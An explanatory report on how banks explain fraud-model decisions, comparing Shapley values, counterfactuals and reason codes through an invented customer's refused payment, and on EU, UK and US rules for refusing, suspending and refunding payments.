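Anna's contributions are much easier to compute on the log-odds scale. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model only adds up weighted inputs, and those inputs vary independently, each Shapley value is the weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average in the comparison group. Anna's value is 1 for each factor, and the average of a yes-or-no factor is the share of payments that have it.

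| Factor | Weight | Share of all payments | Contribution against all payments | Contribution against payments to new payees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | −5.52 | −3.36 |
| New payee | 2.4 | 0.10 | 2.16 | 0 |
| New device | 1.9 | 0.05 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Large amount | 2.1 | 0.02 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Night | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total (exact) | | | 1.40 | 1.40 |

In the last column, the bank compares Anna only with other people paying someone for the first time. Every payment in that group has a new payee, so the new payee can't explain why hers scored higher, and that factor's contribution drops to zero. The column assumes that the other three factors are equally common in both groups. The model, the payment and the score are the same in both columns.

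Both columns are correct. One explains why Anna's payment scored higher than payments in general, and the other explains why it scored higher than other first payments. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the comparison group is part of what a Shapley value measures, not just a computing detail. If a bank stores "new payee: 2.16" without the comparison group, nobody can check the number.

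Shapley values can also hide how factors work together. Suppose a tree model adds 4.3 to the log-odds if both the payee and the device are new, and nothing if only one of them is. If the baseline is a payment where neither is new, each factor gets a Shapley value of 2.15. An investigator who reads "new device: 2.15" will probably assume that a new device is risky by itself, but in this model it isn't.

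The assumption that inputs vary independently also causes problems. To fill in the inputs outside S, the program combines values from different payments, and some combinations could never occur, such as a week-old account with five years of regular transfers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out this weakness in both SHAP and LIME, a method that scores thousands of altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the results.

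Computing time is the other practical limit. The number of subsets grows from 16 for four inputs to about 10^84 for OCBC's 280. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values quickly. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) calls it close to a default choice for fraud models built with XGBoost. For other models, SHAP usually has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets and comparison cases. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once. That is nearly ten seconds per case, about as long as an entire instant transfer is allowed to take.

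Abolfadl had the same problem with the neural network. Searching for the payments that mattered most took 576 milliseconds per explanation, and his limit for the entire decision was 200 milliseconds. He trained a smaller model to imitate the search in 2.4 milliseconds, but he could not tell whether it did so well. The typical payment he tested had only one related payment to choose from, so any method would have picked the same one.

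### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the customer what change would have led to a different decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it as the smallest change to the inputs that changes the output, and suggest that it may suit laypeople better than a technical account. In their example, a loan applicant learns that a 15% lower average debt would have secured the mortgage.

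Anna's total is so close to the threshold that removing any one factor brings her under it.

| What would have been different | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna has paid this person before | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| She sends 4,120 euros or less (ten times her usual 412) | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| She uses her usual phone | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| She pays before 23:00 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

All four statements are true, so no single factor is "the reason" for the refusal. A program that looks for the smallest change in log-odds would choose the late hour, which has the smallest Shapley value. A program that ranks Shapley values against all payments would name the new payee, and both reasons would be correct.

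Unlike Shapley values, counterfactuals depend on the threshold. If the bank had stopped payments at 0.50, paying before 23:00 would no longer have been enough. At 0.25, no single change would have helped Anna, and the bank would have had to name two changes.

A bank can test a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. For money-laundering alerts, Abolfadl prefers statements such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold", because an investigator can look up the payments in the account. An investigator can't match a line such as "transfer speed: 1.3" to anything on a bank statement.

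The test has to cover the whole decision, including any handwritten rules. Anna's record shows that one such rule also fired: "night transfer above 3,000 euros to a new payee". If that rule can stop a payment by itself, her payment would still have been stopped if she had used her usual phone or sent 4,120 euros. She would have had to pay earlier, pay someone she had paid before, or send at most 3,000 euros. In that case, a program that tests only the model would wrongly report that changing the phone or sending 4,120 euros would have let the payment through.

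### From factors to reason codes

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the fraud researchers Jesus, Bento and colleagues describe a typical way to turn inputs' contributions into readable reasons. They sorted the inputs by the size of their contribution to the score, kept the top six, replaced each technical name with a plain description and converted the values into familiar units, such as seconds into days. They showed factors that raised the score in red and factors that lowered it in green.

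Anna's bank does the same with the top three. When her payment is compared with all payments, these are the new payee (2.16), the amount (2.06) and the device (1.81), which are the codes in her record. If the bank compared her payment only with payments to new payees, "late-night payment" would replace "First payment to this payee".

The other methods need their own ways of turning results into phrases. In a decision tree, the bank can attach a phrase to each question and list the answers that led to the refusal. With counterfactuals, it can write one phrase per change, but it needs a rule for choosing among several. It might choose changes that the customer can make. Anna can wait until morning, for example, but she cannot turn a new payee into someone she has paid before. The bank also has to consider that a phrase such as "send less than 4,120 euros" would help a thief.

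When a model has many inputs, related ones can share a large contribution and each rank low. Suppose a mule model measures the ratio of money in to money out over four periods, and each ratio adds 0.5 to the score. Together they add 2.0, but any single input that adds 0.6 will rank above each of them. The bank can avoid this by adding up the contributions of related inputs before it ranks them. At OCBC, the 15 inputs with the largest average contributions made up only about 46% of the total across all 280, so a top-ten list may leave out a large part of what drove a score.

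A reason code can also be accurate but unfit to send. The strongest input in OCBC's model was the customer's age, and older customers got higher scores, so "You are 71" would be an accurate reason code. Revealing the influence of age is arguably the best use of the method, since developers and supervisors can now ask whether age belongs in the model.

### How much the reasons vary

The same payment can get different reasons from different methods, from reruns of one method, and from models that agree on the score.

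Jesus and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method made for decision trees, to the same fraud model with 111 inputs. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their six factors. One factor appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) used two versions of SHAP to rank the inputs of one neural fraud model on 200 transactions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

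Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same case, each time with a fresh sample of 100 comparison cases. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual leading factor kept its place in about 96% of runs. A high-confidence prediction did not guarantee stable reasons. When the researchers condensed the comparison group into a few typical cases, the runs agreed much better. But on the borrower data, the top three factors then differed from those for the full group by more than the researchers' reference level in 78% to 90% of comparisons, so a bank could mistake consistent reasons for accurate ones.

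TreeSHAP's results do not vary between runs. Thackshanaramana ran it ten times on the same input and got identical results. A bank with a tree model can therefore reproduce the reasons for a score exactly if it keeps the model and the comparison group.

Retraining a model can still change the reasons computed from its scores. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the top five factors for every pair of retrained versions of a model, 190 pairs in all. The overlap, measured as the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model and 0.38 for a neural network. Two versions of the network therefore typically shared fewer than three of their top five factors. The study covered freight rather than fraud, but its findings may matter to fraud teams because they retrain more often than most.

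Thackshanaramana made the broadest comparison, using four tree-based models and one logistic regression and keeping only the cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the two factor rankings had a correlation below 0.5. At least one of the top three factors differed in 76.8% of comparisons, and none matched in 8.0%. The tree models' rankings were far more similar to each other than to the logistic model's.

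He concludes that the type of model determines the explanation, which may be too strong. He used exact TreeSHAP for the trees but a sampling method with 1,000 samples for the logistic model, so part of the difference between them may come from the software. His most striking result, perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, is probably an artefact too. XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so he was most likely comparing identical models.

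His remedy is still useful. A bank usually trains several candidate models before choosing one, and it can keep the others to check explanations. If the candidates' rankings have an average correlation above 0.7, a further model's explanation agrees 89.2% of the time. If the correlation is below 0.5, it agrees only 34.1% of the time, and he advises against presenting any one model's reasons as definitive.

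### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

An explanation can be stable and faithful to the model without helping the person who reads it. Jesus and colleagues, several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether explanations helped three professional analysts review real orders from an online retailer. The retailer's model could not clearly accept or reject these orders, and half were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 orders from the data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 900 with both a score and an explanation, 300 for each of three explanation methods.

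They were right 62% of the time with the data alone. With the score, they worked 25% faster but were right only 51% of the time, which is about chance level. Explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The explanations may therefore have recovered some of the accuracy lost because of the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, allowed analysts to pass a case to a senior colleague, and used 500 orders for each condition. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random factors and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Their main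 measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer, rather than accuracy.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| … and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| … and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| … and random factors | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
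| … and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

This time the score helped, mainly by making the analysts faster. The genuine explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions, and sham explanations did about as well as genuine ones. The drop in fraud caught was not statistically significant, since each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts nevertheless felt better informed, and were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. A bank will therefore learn little about whether explanations work by asking its investigators whether they like them.

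Both experiments had three participants, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. The decisions took about a minute and concerned shop orders, where the analyst could see most of the relevant facts. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case an explanation would add nothing.

Results from other fields fit that suspicion. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies in which people judged hotel and product reviews with the help of a model. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about which hotel reviews were fake. The two tasks differed greatly in how much an explanation could improve on people's unaided decisions. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply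 what they lack. For mule accounts, this might be links between accounts, which an investigator can't see in one customer's statement.

### Reasons drafted by language models

OCBC first gave its analysts a chart of Shapley values next to each mule score. The analysts found the charts slow to read, so the bank passes the ten largest contributions to a language model, which writes a short account of the warning signs. The instructions allow it to cite only those ten inputs. An analyst reads about "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline" instead of seeing a variable name and the number 0.34.

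Zhang and colleagues tested three open language models from 2025 on 20 alerts. Evaluators rated the factual accuracy of each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The models averaged 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55, and OCBC chose the best. The most common errors were exaggerated Shapley values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreadings of the ratio between money in and money out. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Because all 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, the test could not show whether a fluent text makes an innocent customer look guilty.

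Under the old handwritten rules, OCBC's analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month as mule accounts, or about 129. With the new system they confirmed 89% of 302, or about 269. It's unclear how much the explanations contributed, because OCBC changed the detection model at the same time and no group of analysts worked with the new scores without the texts. The analysts who read the texts also decided which alerts counted as confirmed, so a persuasive text could raise the confirmation rate by itself. They said the texts made their work easier, but the experiment with sham explanations is a reason not to take that as proof.

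Other systems go further and write investigation reports. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that investigates card-fraud alerts step by step and writes an explanatory report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models work together to draft suspicious activity reports, the American and British name for STRs. One model checks the drafts, and human investigators revise them. Naik and colleagues name invented facts as a main risk.

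*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews this work. The test of Shuster's assistant covered 500 investigations and mainly checked whether it found the evidence and reasoned consistently. The review argues that tests of such systems should also cover how faithful their texts are to the evidence, whether the texts help analysts, and whether analysts start to accept them without checking.

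Abolfadl found an example of unfaithful text in his own system, which used a fixed template and no language model. The template required a list of suspicious payments. When an alert rested on an overall indicator, such as total turnover, the draft meant for the authorities read "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by an empty list. The program now states that such an indicator identifies no particular transaction and does not by itself justify a report.

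A language model may be more useful for giving a second opinion on a case than for putting the reasons for its score into words. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gives difficult cases to a language-model investigator, along with the classifier's explanation and similar past cases. It then examines whether disagreement between the investigator and the classifier can identify the cases a person should review.

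### Does the explanation account for the decision?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite her for the point that SHAP or LIME may misrepresent the model. They also cite Bordt and colleagues, who argue that when the firm and the customer have opposing interests, no method yields a single true reason, and the firm can pick the explanation that suits it.

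OCBC's age factor shows how that could happen. If a bank compared each customer only with others of the same age, age would drop out of every explanation, just as the new payee drops out of Anna's, even though the model still used age. Each explanation would be mathematically correct. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* also cites research that built biased models with harmless-looking SHAP and LIME explanations.

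Defenders of after-the-fact methods can argue that whether an explanation misrepresents the model depends on the method. TreeSHAP's contributions sum exactly to the model's output, and a counterfactual is the model's output for a changed input. Disagreement between two models' explanations also does not prove that one of them is false. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that differing attributions are not conclusive evidence that models work by different mechanisms. When several inputs measure nearly the same behaviour, two models may attribute its effect to different inputs.

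Even with a readable model, the bank has to choose an explanation. Anna's model has four weights, and it still yields two lists of contributions and four counterfactuals. But anyone with the weights can check which comparison the bank chose and what it left out. A supervisor can get a similar check on an opaque model if the bank fixes the method and the comparison group in advance and lets outsiders rerun the calculation.

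Neither kind of model shows why a factor deserves its weight. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* calls the top factors in its fraud model causally consistent with fraud because the model performed worse without them. The drop in performance shows that the model relied on those factors, but a factor can predict fraud without causing it. Anna's new payee counts against her because past frauds often went to new payees, and the weight of 2.4 contains no information about the person she was paying.

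An after-the-fact explanation can account for a decision that the system made alone. The model, rules and threshold then determine the outcome, so the bank can run a counterfactual through all of them and truthfully tell Anna what stopped her payment, though this may not satisfy the law. If an investigator decides, the computed reasons explain only the alert. Investigator 4417 closed Anna's alert after a phone call, and only the written note from 08:31 can explain that decision.

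Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept Rudin's position only in part. They would let financial firms use complex models that perform better but are harder to explain, provided the firms manage the risks and add safeguards. Abolfadl asks that anyone who uses after-the-fact explanations publish how far those explanations depart from the model. His system also records the explanation it presented and the model version in a tamper-evident log at the moment of the decision. Anna's bank stores its reason codes but not how it got them. To let the court expert recompute them in two years, it would also have to store the method and its software version, the comparison group and, for any method that samples, the random seed.

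## Refusing or suspending a payment

Anna's bank refused her payment within a second of receiving it. Her record contains three reason codes, but payments law determines whether the bank had to give her those reasons and whether they justified the refusal. The current rules come from PSD2. The PSR would replace them with far more detailed ones, probably from late 2028.

### The rule in force

Article 79 of PSD2 requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer, unless another law forbids it. If possible, the bank must also give its reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. It must do this at the earliest opportunity, and for an ordinary transfer no later than the end of the next business day.

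This does little to help Anna. The words "if possible" allow the bank to give vague reasons or none. The correction procedure would help her if the bank had mistaken her old phone for a new one. But she was using a new phone to pay someone new, so the bank's suspicion was wrong even though its facts were correct.

Article 79 also forbids banks from refusing an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's framework contract, the standing agreement for the account. PSD2 imposes no general duty on banks to stop payments that look fraudulent, although money-laundering law can require them to. Banks therefore reserve a right in their contracts to refuse suspicious payments, and the wording largely determines how strong the suspicion must be.

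### Where the PSR stands

Parliament is due to vote in plenary on 14 December on the text that the Council adopted on 29 October, and is unlikely to change it. Parliament's economic committee approved that text on 1 December. In May, the committee backed the political agreement by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), and Berryman reports that its chair said then that she would recommend accepting the Council's text unamended.

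After the vote, the two institutions still have to sign and publish the regulation. It enters into force on the twentieth day after publication and applies 21 months later, except for two articles on name checks, which apply after 27 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's note *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported a staggered start 18 to 21 months after publication, so some provisions may apply a little earlier.

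The article numbers below come from the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of 17 April. Labels such as "83a" are drafting numbers that EU lawyers normally change before publication, so firms should look for these rules by subject in the final version.

### Suspend, ask, decide

Like PSD2, Article 65 of the PSR requires the payer's bank to execute an order that meets the conditions of the contract, unless the law provides otherwise. It would also create a new duty to suspend a payment when the bank has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud. Those reasons can come from transaction monitoring or from any other relevant information, such as a warning from another bank.

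The grounds for refusing a payment cannot come from the name check alone, in which the payee's bank compares the name the payer typed with the account holder's name. Customers have the right to go ahead despite a mismatch, and a bank that refused every mismatched payment would take that right away.

After suspending the payment, the bank must tell the payer without undue delay what information or action it needs, in enough detail for the payer to understand the risk. It must make all reasonable efforts to reach the payer, and the payer must be able to reach the bank at any time. The bank then decides whether to make the payment based on the payer's answer, or without an answer if none arrives by the deadline for the transfer.

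A bank that refuses a payment must give the payer the specific reasons and a procedure for correcting the decision, unless another law forbids the notice. The words "if possible" no longer limit this duty, and the payer can contest the decision itself as well as any factual mistake behind it. The bank must also notify the payee's bank, and it cannot charge a fee for refusing a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

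| Step | Ordinary transfer | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the payment | Before execution | Before execution, in real time |
| Suspend if there are justified reasons | Required | Required, but only for seconds |
| Tell the payer what the bank needs to know | Without undue delay | Not required |
| Decide | By the end of the next business day | Within ten seconds of receiving the order |
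| Give specific reasons for a refusal | Without undue delay, and by the end of the next business day | Within the same ten seconds |

If Anna had sent an ordinary transfer late on Tuesday 10 November, her bank would have had until at least the end of Wednesday. The investigator phoned her at 08:20 on Wednesday and closed the alert at 08:31. Under the PSR, the bank could then have released the original payment, so she would not have needed to send it again.

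### Ten seconds

Anna chose an instant transfer. Her bank received the order at 22:40:07 UTC, so the money had to reach the payee's account by 22:40:17. For instant transfers, the PSR would keep this ten-second limit and drop the duty to consult the payer, because ten seconds is too short for a useful conversation. The bank would decide based on its monitoring and any other information it had.

The bank cannot hold an instant transfer overnight, so it can only execute or refuse it. If the 1,000 honest customers whose payments it stops in the invented month had used instant transfers, they would all have to order their payments again.

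The bank also has to send its specific reasons before 22:40:17, so a program has to write them, and the slower ways of estimating Shapley values take too long. A refusal that no person has reviewed may also count as a solely automated decision. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) allows such refusals only with suitable safeguards for the customer.

A bank can gain time by asking its questions earlier. The ten seconds start when it receives the order, and the recitals treat security checks before that point as separate. The bank could score the payment while Anna is still on the confirmation screen and ask whether someone has phoned her and told her to pay. The PSR neither requires nor forbids this. It would work less well when the fraudster is still on the phone and can tell the victim what to answer.

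### Is an unusual payment a suspicious one?

Article 65 does not define objectively justified reasons, but it says the fact that an order is unusual "shall not by itself constitute objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud". A recital adds that an unusual payment can be an early sign of fraud that the bank may need to investigate. The bank should consider the circumstances of the payment together with its wider assessment of current fraud risks.

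All four of Anna's factors reflect something unusual. The new payee, the new phone and the large amount depart from her own habits, and only one payment in ten takes place at night.

On a strict reading, the bank would need a fact that points to a crime to refuse the payment. Anna's record contains none, because its four unusual facts show only that the payment is very unusual. On that reading, a model that mostly measures departures from habit could raise alerts but could not justify a refusal.

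The looser reading relies on the words "by itself" and fits the text better. The model's weights come from past payments that turned out to be fraudulent, so it does not score how rare a payment is. A transfer of exactly 1.11 euros would also be unusual for Anna, but it would not raise her score. Banks often see a large payment from a new phone to a new payee when a thief has taken over an account, and Article 83 requires them to take known fraud scenarios into account.

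The bank would have to prove that link, and its figures only partly support it. After correction for the training data, Anna's payment had roughly a 4% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 0.01% for the average payment in the invented month. That is 400 times the normal risk, but about 24 of every 25 such payments would still be honest. The PSR sets no minimum probability. If a court required more than 50%, the bank would have to release nearly everything it now stops, which can hardly be the purpose of a law that makes monitoring compulsory. Even so, a refusal based only on these four factors would be open to challenge.

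Anna's reason codes would weaken the bank's case. "First payment to this payee", "unusual amount" and "new device" are specific, as Article 65 requires, but they describe only how the payment is unusual and give no reason to suspect fraud. A description of the pattern would be more accurate, for example: "This payment resembles cases in which someone else has taken over a customer's account."

The handwritten rule that also fired, "night transfer above 3,000 euros to a new payee", is an even weaker ground. It has no learned weights, so the bank would need its own figures on how many of the payments the rule caught were fraudulent.

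Other facts in the record could settle the matter either way.

| Additional fact | Effect on the case for refusing |
|---|---|
| Another bank has reported the payee's account for fraud | Strengthens it most, because it concerns this payee and not Anna's habits |
| The session shows signs of malware | Strengthens it |
| The payee's name does not match the account | Strengthens it, but cannot be the only ground |
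| Anna's card was used in Lisbon and Vienna twenty minutes apart | Strengthens it; a recital gives a similar example as a reason for blocking a card |
| Anna confirmed the new phone earlier through a second channel | Weakens it, because the new phone no longer suggests a thief |

The rule on unusual payments also restrains banks that would otherwise refuse too many payments. Suppose a phone call to check a payment costs the bank 10 euros, and the bank expects to bear the loss if a 4,800-euro payment is fraudulent. Stopping the payment then saves money whenever the chance of fraud is above about 0.2%. At that threshold, a bank that considered only its own costs would hold up around 500 honest payments for each fraudulent one.

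### Blocking the card or the app

A bank may want to stop every payment from Anna's phone. Article 51 would let it block a payment instrument, such as a card or an app, for objectively justified reasons relating to the instrument's security or suspected fraudulent use. The bank must give the customer the specific reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless the law forbids it. It must check within two business days whether the reasons still hold, and lift the block once they no longer do.

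Article 68 of PSD2 has a similar rule but sets no deadline for the check. It lets the bank withhold its reasons if giving them would compromise security. The PSR text drops that exception, so the bank can withhold its reasons only if the law prohibits telling the customer.

Article 51 would also make a new phone a weaker sign of fraud. When a customer activates the bank's app remotely on another phone, the activation would take effect only after four hours, and the bank would have to notify the customer through different channels. Customers could shorten the delay or opt out, but that change would also take effect only after the delay. This would make it harder for a thief to use stolen login details to make a payment immediately. If Anna's phone had gone through this procedure, "new device" should carry less weight than the 1.9 in her bank's model, and the bank would have to retrain the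 model or keep refusing payments based on an outdated assumption.

### The payee's bank

The bank that receives the money often has better evidence of fraud than the payer's bank, as it did with the three-week-old account that took eleven transfers from strangers and forwarded the money the same evening. For its monitoring under Article 83, the receiving bank may use data on the payee, the payee's account and its history, and the transaction (including the payer's name), as well as information shared by other banks. The list leaves out data on the payer's device and session, which the receiving bank normally cannot see.

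Nonnemann (2026), in *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*, notes that the PSR also expressly allows providers to process special categories of personal data where necessary. A payment to a clinic or a church, for example, can reveal someone's health or religion.

Article 69 has two levels, although the European Parliament's summary of the deal describes a simple duty to freeze suspicious transactions. If the payee's bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, it may withhold the funds and return them to the payer's bank. If the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible", it must do so. Under a recital, the second level requires strong, consistent and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. According to the recital, the bar is this high for fear of "de-risking", in which banks drop customers to avoid liability.

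When a twelfth transfer reaches that account, the pattern probably gives the bank objectively justified reasons to refuse or suspend it. But the holder might be collecting money for a group holiday and passing it on to a travel agent. If three of the eleven earlier senders have already reported the account as fraudulent, that explanation becomes very hard to defend, and the bank would probably have to return the money.

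For an instant transfer, the payee's bank has to notify the payer's bank within the same ten seconds, counted from when the payer's bank received the order. The longer the payer's bank spends on its own check, the less time the payee's bank has. The payer's bank must then restore the payer's account immediately and explain that fraud prevention measures stopped the money from reaching the payee.

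### Passing suspicions on

Article 83a would require banks to join arrangements for sharing fraud data. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect a customer of fraud would share details of the payment and its reasons for suspicion, but not behavioural data such as how the customer types. The banks would first have to assess the data protection risks together. A bank could not close an account or turn away a new customer solely because of information from another bank, without making its own assessment.

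A false positive can do more damage when a bank shares it than when it causes a single refusal. Suppose Anna's bank wrongly reports her payee's account to other banks as suspected of fraud at 23:41, and an investigator clears the payment at 08:31. By then, the other banks may have given payments to that account higher risk scores. Article 83a contains no procedure for withdrawing a report. Article 19 of the GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring a firm that corrects or erases personal data to tell those who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A bank's audit trail should therefore record which firms received each report.

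### The log as evidence

Under the PSR, the payer's bank would have to refund a payment unless it could prove that both banks had monitored it. Proving this would require records from the payee's bank, so banks will probably need a standard message confirming that the payee's bank ran its check. If the payee's bank failed to monitor the payment, it would have to reimburse the payer's bank.

This refund duty covers "a transaction", with no requirement that the payment was fraudulent. On a literal reading, a customer who regretted a purchase could ask for proof of monitoring and get the money back if the bank had lost the log. A recital limits refunds to payments that resulted from fraud, and a court would probably follow it, but banks cannot be sure until a court has ruled.

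It is also unclear whether a faulty check, like those at Coinbase Europe, counts as monitoring. A customer could argue that it does not, and the bank would then need its test results from that day as well as the score.

Article 65 requires a harder kind of proof. If the bank had justified reasons to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment, the payer bears no loss. The bank has to prove that it did not breach the article, which in effect means proving that it had no good reason for suspicion. Suppose that retraining had lowered Anna's score to 0.799, the bank had let the payment through, and a thief had made it. Since the bank stops 1,070 payments in a million, Anna would point out that hers scored higher than 99.8% of all payments. The bank would reply that the payment was merely unusual, relying on the same sentence that makes its refusals hard to defend.

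The customer has several routes to a refund.

| Situation | What the payer gets | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The payer did not authorise the payment | Refund by the end of the next business day; if the bank has justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the payer, it has 15 business days to investigate | 56 |
| A fraudster posed as the consumer's own bank | Refund within 15 business days of the notice and police report, unless the bank has justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer | 59 |
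| A bank did not carry out the name check correctly | Refund without delay | 57 |
| The payer's bank cannot show that both banks monitored the payment | Refund, unless the payer acted fraudulently | 83 |
| The payer's bank had justified reasons but did not suspend | No loss for the payer, unless the payer acted fraudulently | 65 |
| The payee's bank released the money despite clear and incontrovertible reasons | No loss for the payer, unless the payer acted fraudulently | 69 |

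Under the last three rows, even careless customers are protected unless they commit fraud themselves. This matters for the many victims whom fraudsters persuade to pay. The Portugal Brief explains that Article 59 does not cover someone who pays a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser. Those victims would have to rely on the bank's failure to monitor or suspend payments, so their cases would depend on the logs. Customers would have up to 18 months after the debit to notify the bank, compared with 13 now. The April text lets banks keep monitoring data for up to five years after the customer leaves.

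The PSR would partly weaken the present protection for payments that the customer never authorised. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A fake buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about 700 euros. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled on 15 October that the bank must refund her first and can then try to recover the money from her if it proves gross negligence. Under PSD2, a bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer committed the fraud and reports this suspicion to the national authority. The PSR would also let a bank with justified reasons to suspect gross negligence withhold the refund for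 up to 15 business days while it investigates.

### The UK lets banks wait

Since 30 October 2024, an amendment to the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 has allowed the payer's bank to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the order resulted from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and it must need the time to contact the payer or a third party, such as the police. The rule covers sterling transfers within the UK that the payer initiates.

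The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the first business day after receipt. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from the customer, unless the law forbids this. It must compensate the customer for any interest or charges that the delay causes. If the bank decides not to pay, the old rules on refusals, copied from PSD2, still apply.

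If Anna lived in London and her bank received the order on Tuesday 10 November, it could hold the payment until the end of Monday 16 November. The rule also covers payments through the Faster Payments system, which normally arrive within seconds, because UK law has no equivalent of the EU's ten-second limit. The bank could therefore have held her instant payment overnight, phoned her at 08:20 and released it. A customer who is buying a house or paying wages may lose more from a delay of four business days than from an immediate refusal, which leaves time to find another way to pay.

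British banks have a strong reason to use this power, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most consumers who are scammed into sending money through Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

### The United States requires little explanation

American law leaves most of this to contracts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs wire transfers. A bank need not accept a payment order unless it has agreed to. It can reject one by sending a notice, without giving reasons, but it may owe interest if it neither executes the order nor sends the notice.

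The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers most other electronic payments by consumers, including transfers through apps such as Zelle. It makes a bank liable for damages if the bank fails to carry out a properly instructed transfer according to the account's terms. Banks therefore use those terms to reserve the right to delay or decline suspicious payments. They must describe their liability for failed transfers when a customer signs up, but no general federal rule entitles Anna to the reasons for one declined payment.

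Other American rules show that explanations are feasible. A bank that holds a deposited cheque longer than usual because it doubts the cheque will clear must send a written notice with the reason and the date the money will be available. A bank receiving a payment through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, can ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled to the money. Some states also let banks hold payments to protect older or vulnerable customers. Texas, for example, allows a hold of ten business days when a bank suspects financial exploitation.

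### What banks object to, and what consumers reply

Banks object most strongly to paying for crimes that begin elsewhere. The European Banking Federation has argued that telephone companies and online platforms should share the responsibility, since fraudsters reach their victims through faked caller numbers and advertisements. The PSR partly addresses this objection in a recital, which states that banks should be able to recover refunds from a platform that knew about illegal content, failed to remove it and so lost its legal immunity. Consumer groups can reply that victims have even less chance than banks of recovering money from a platform.

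Banks also warn that generous refunds make customers careless. The legislators partly accepted this, and in the recitals they reject a refund for every fraud as disproportionate, costly and likely to reduce vigilance, which explains the narrow scope of Article 59. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, wanted refunds for a wider range of scams, and Parliament's 2024 position would have extended them to scams in which fraudsters pose as organisations other than the bank.

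The loss figures favour the consumer side. In Ireland, users bore 84 million of the 112.7 million euros lost to payment fraud in 2025, about 75%, according to Central Bank of Ireland figures in EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). People who already bear most of the losses have plenty of reason to be careful. The figures weaken the banks' argument but do not refute it, because they do not show how users would behave if banks covered the losses.

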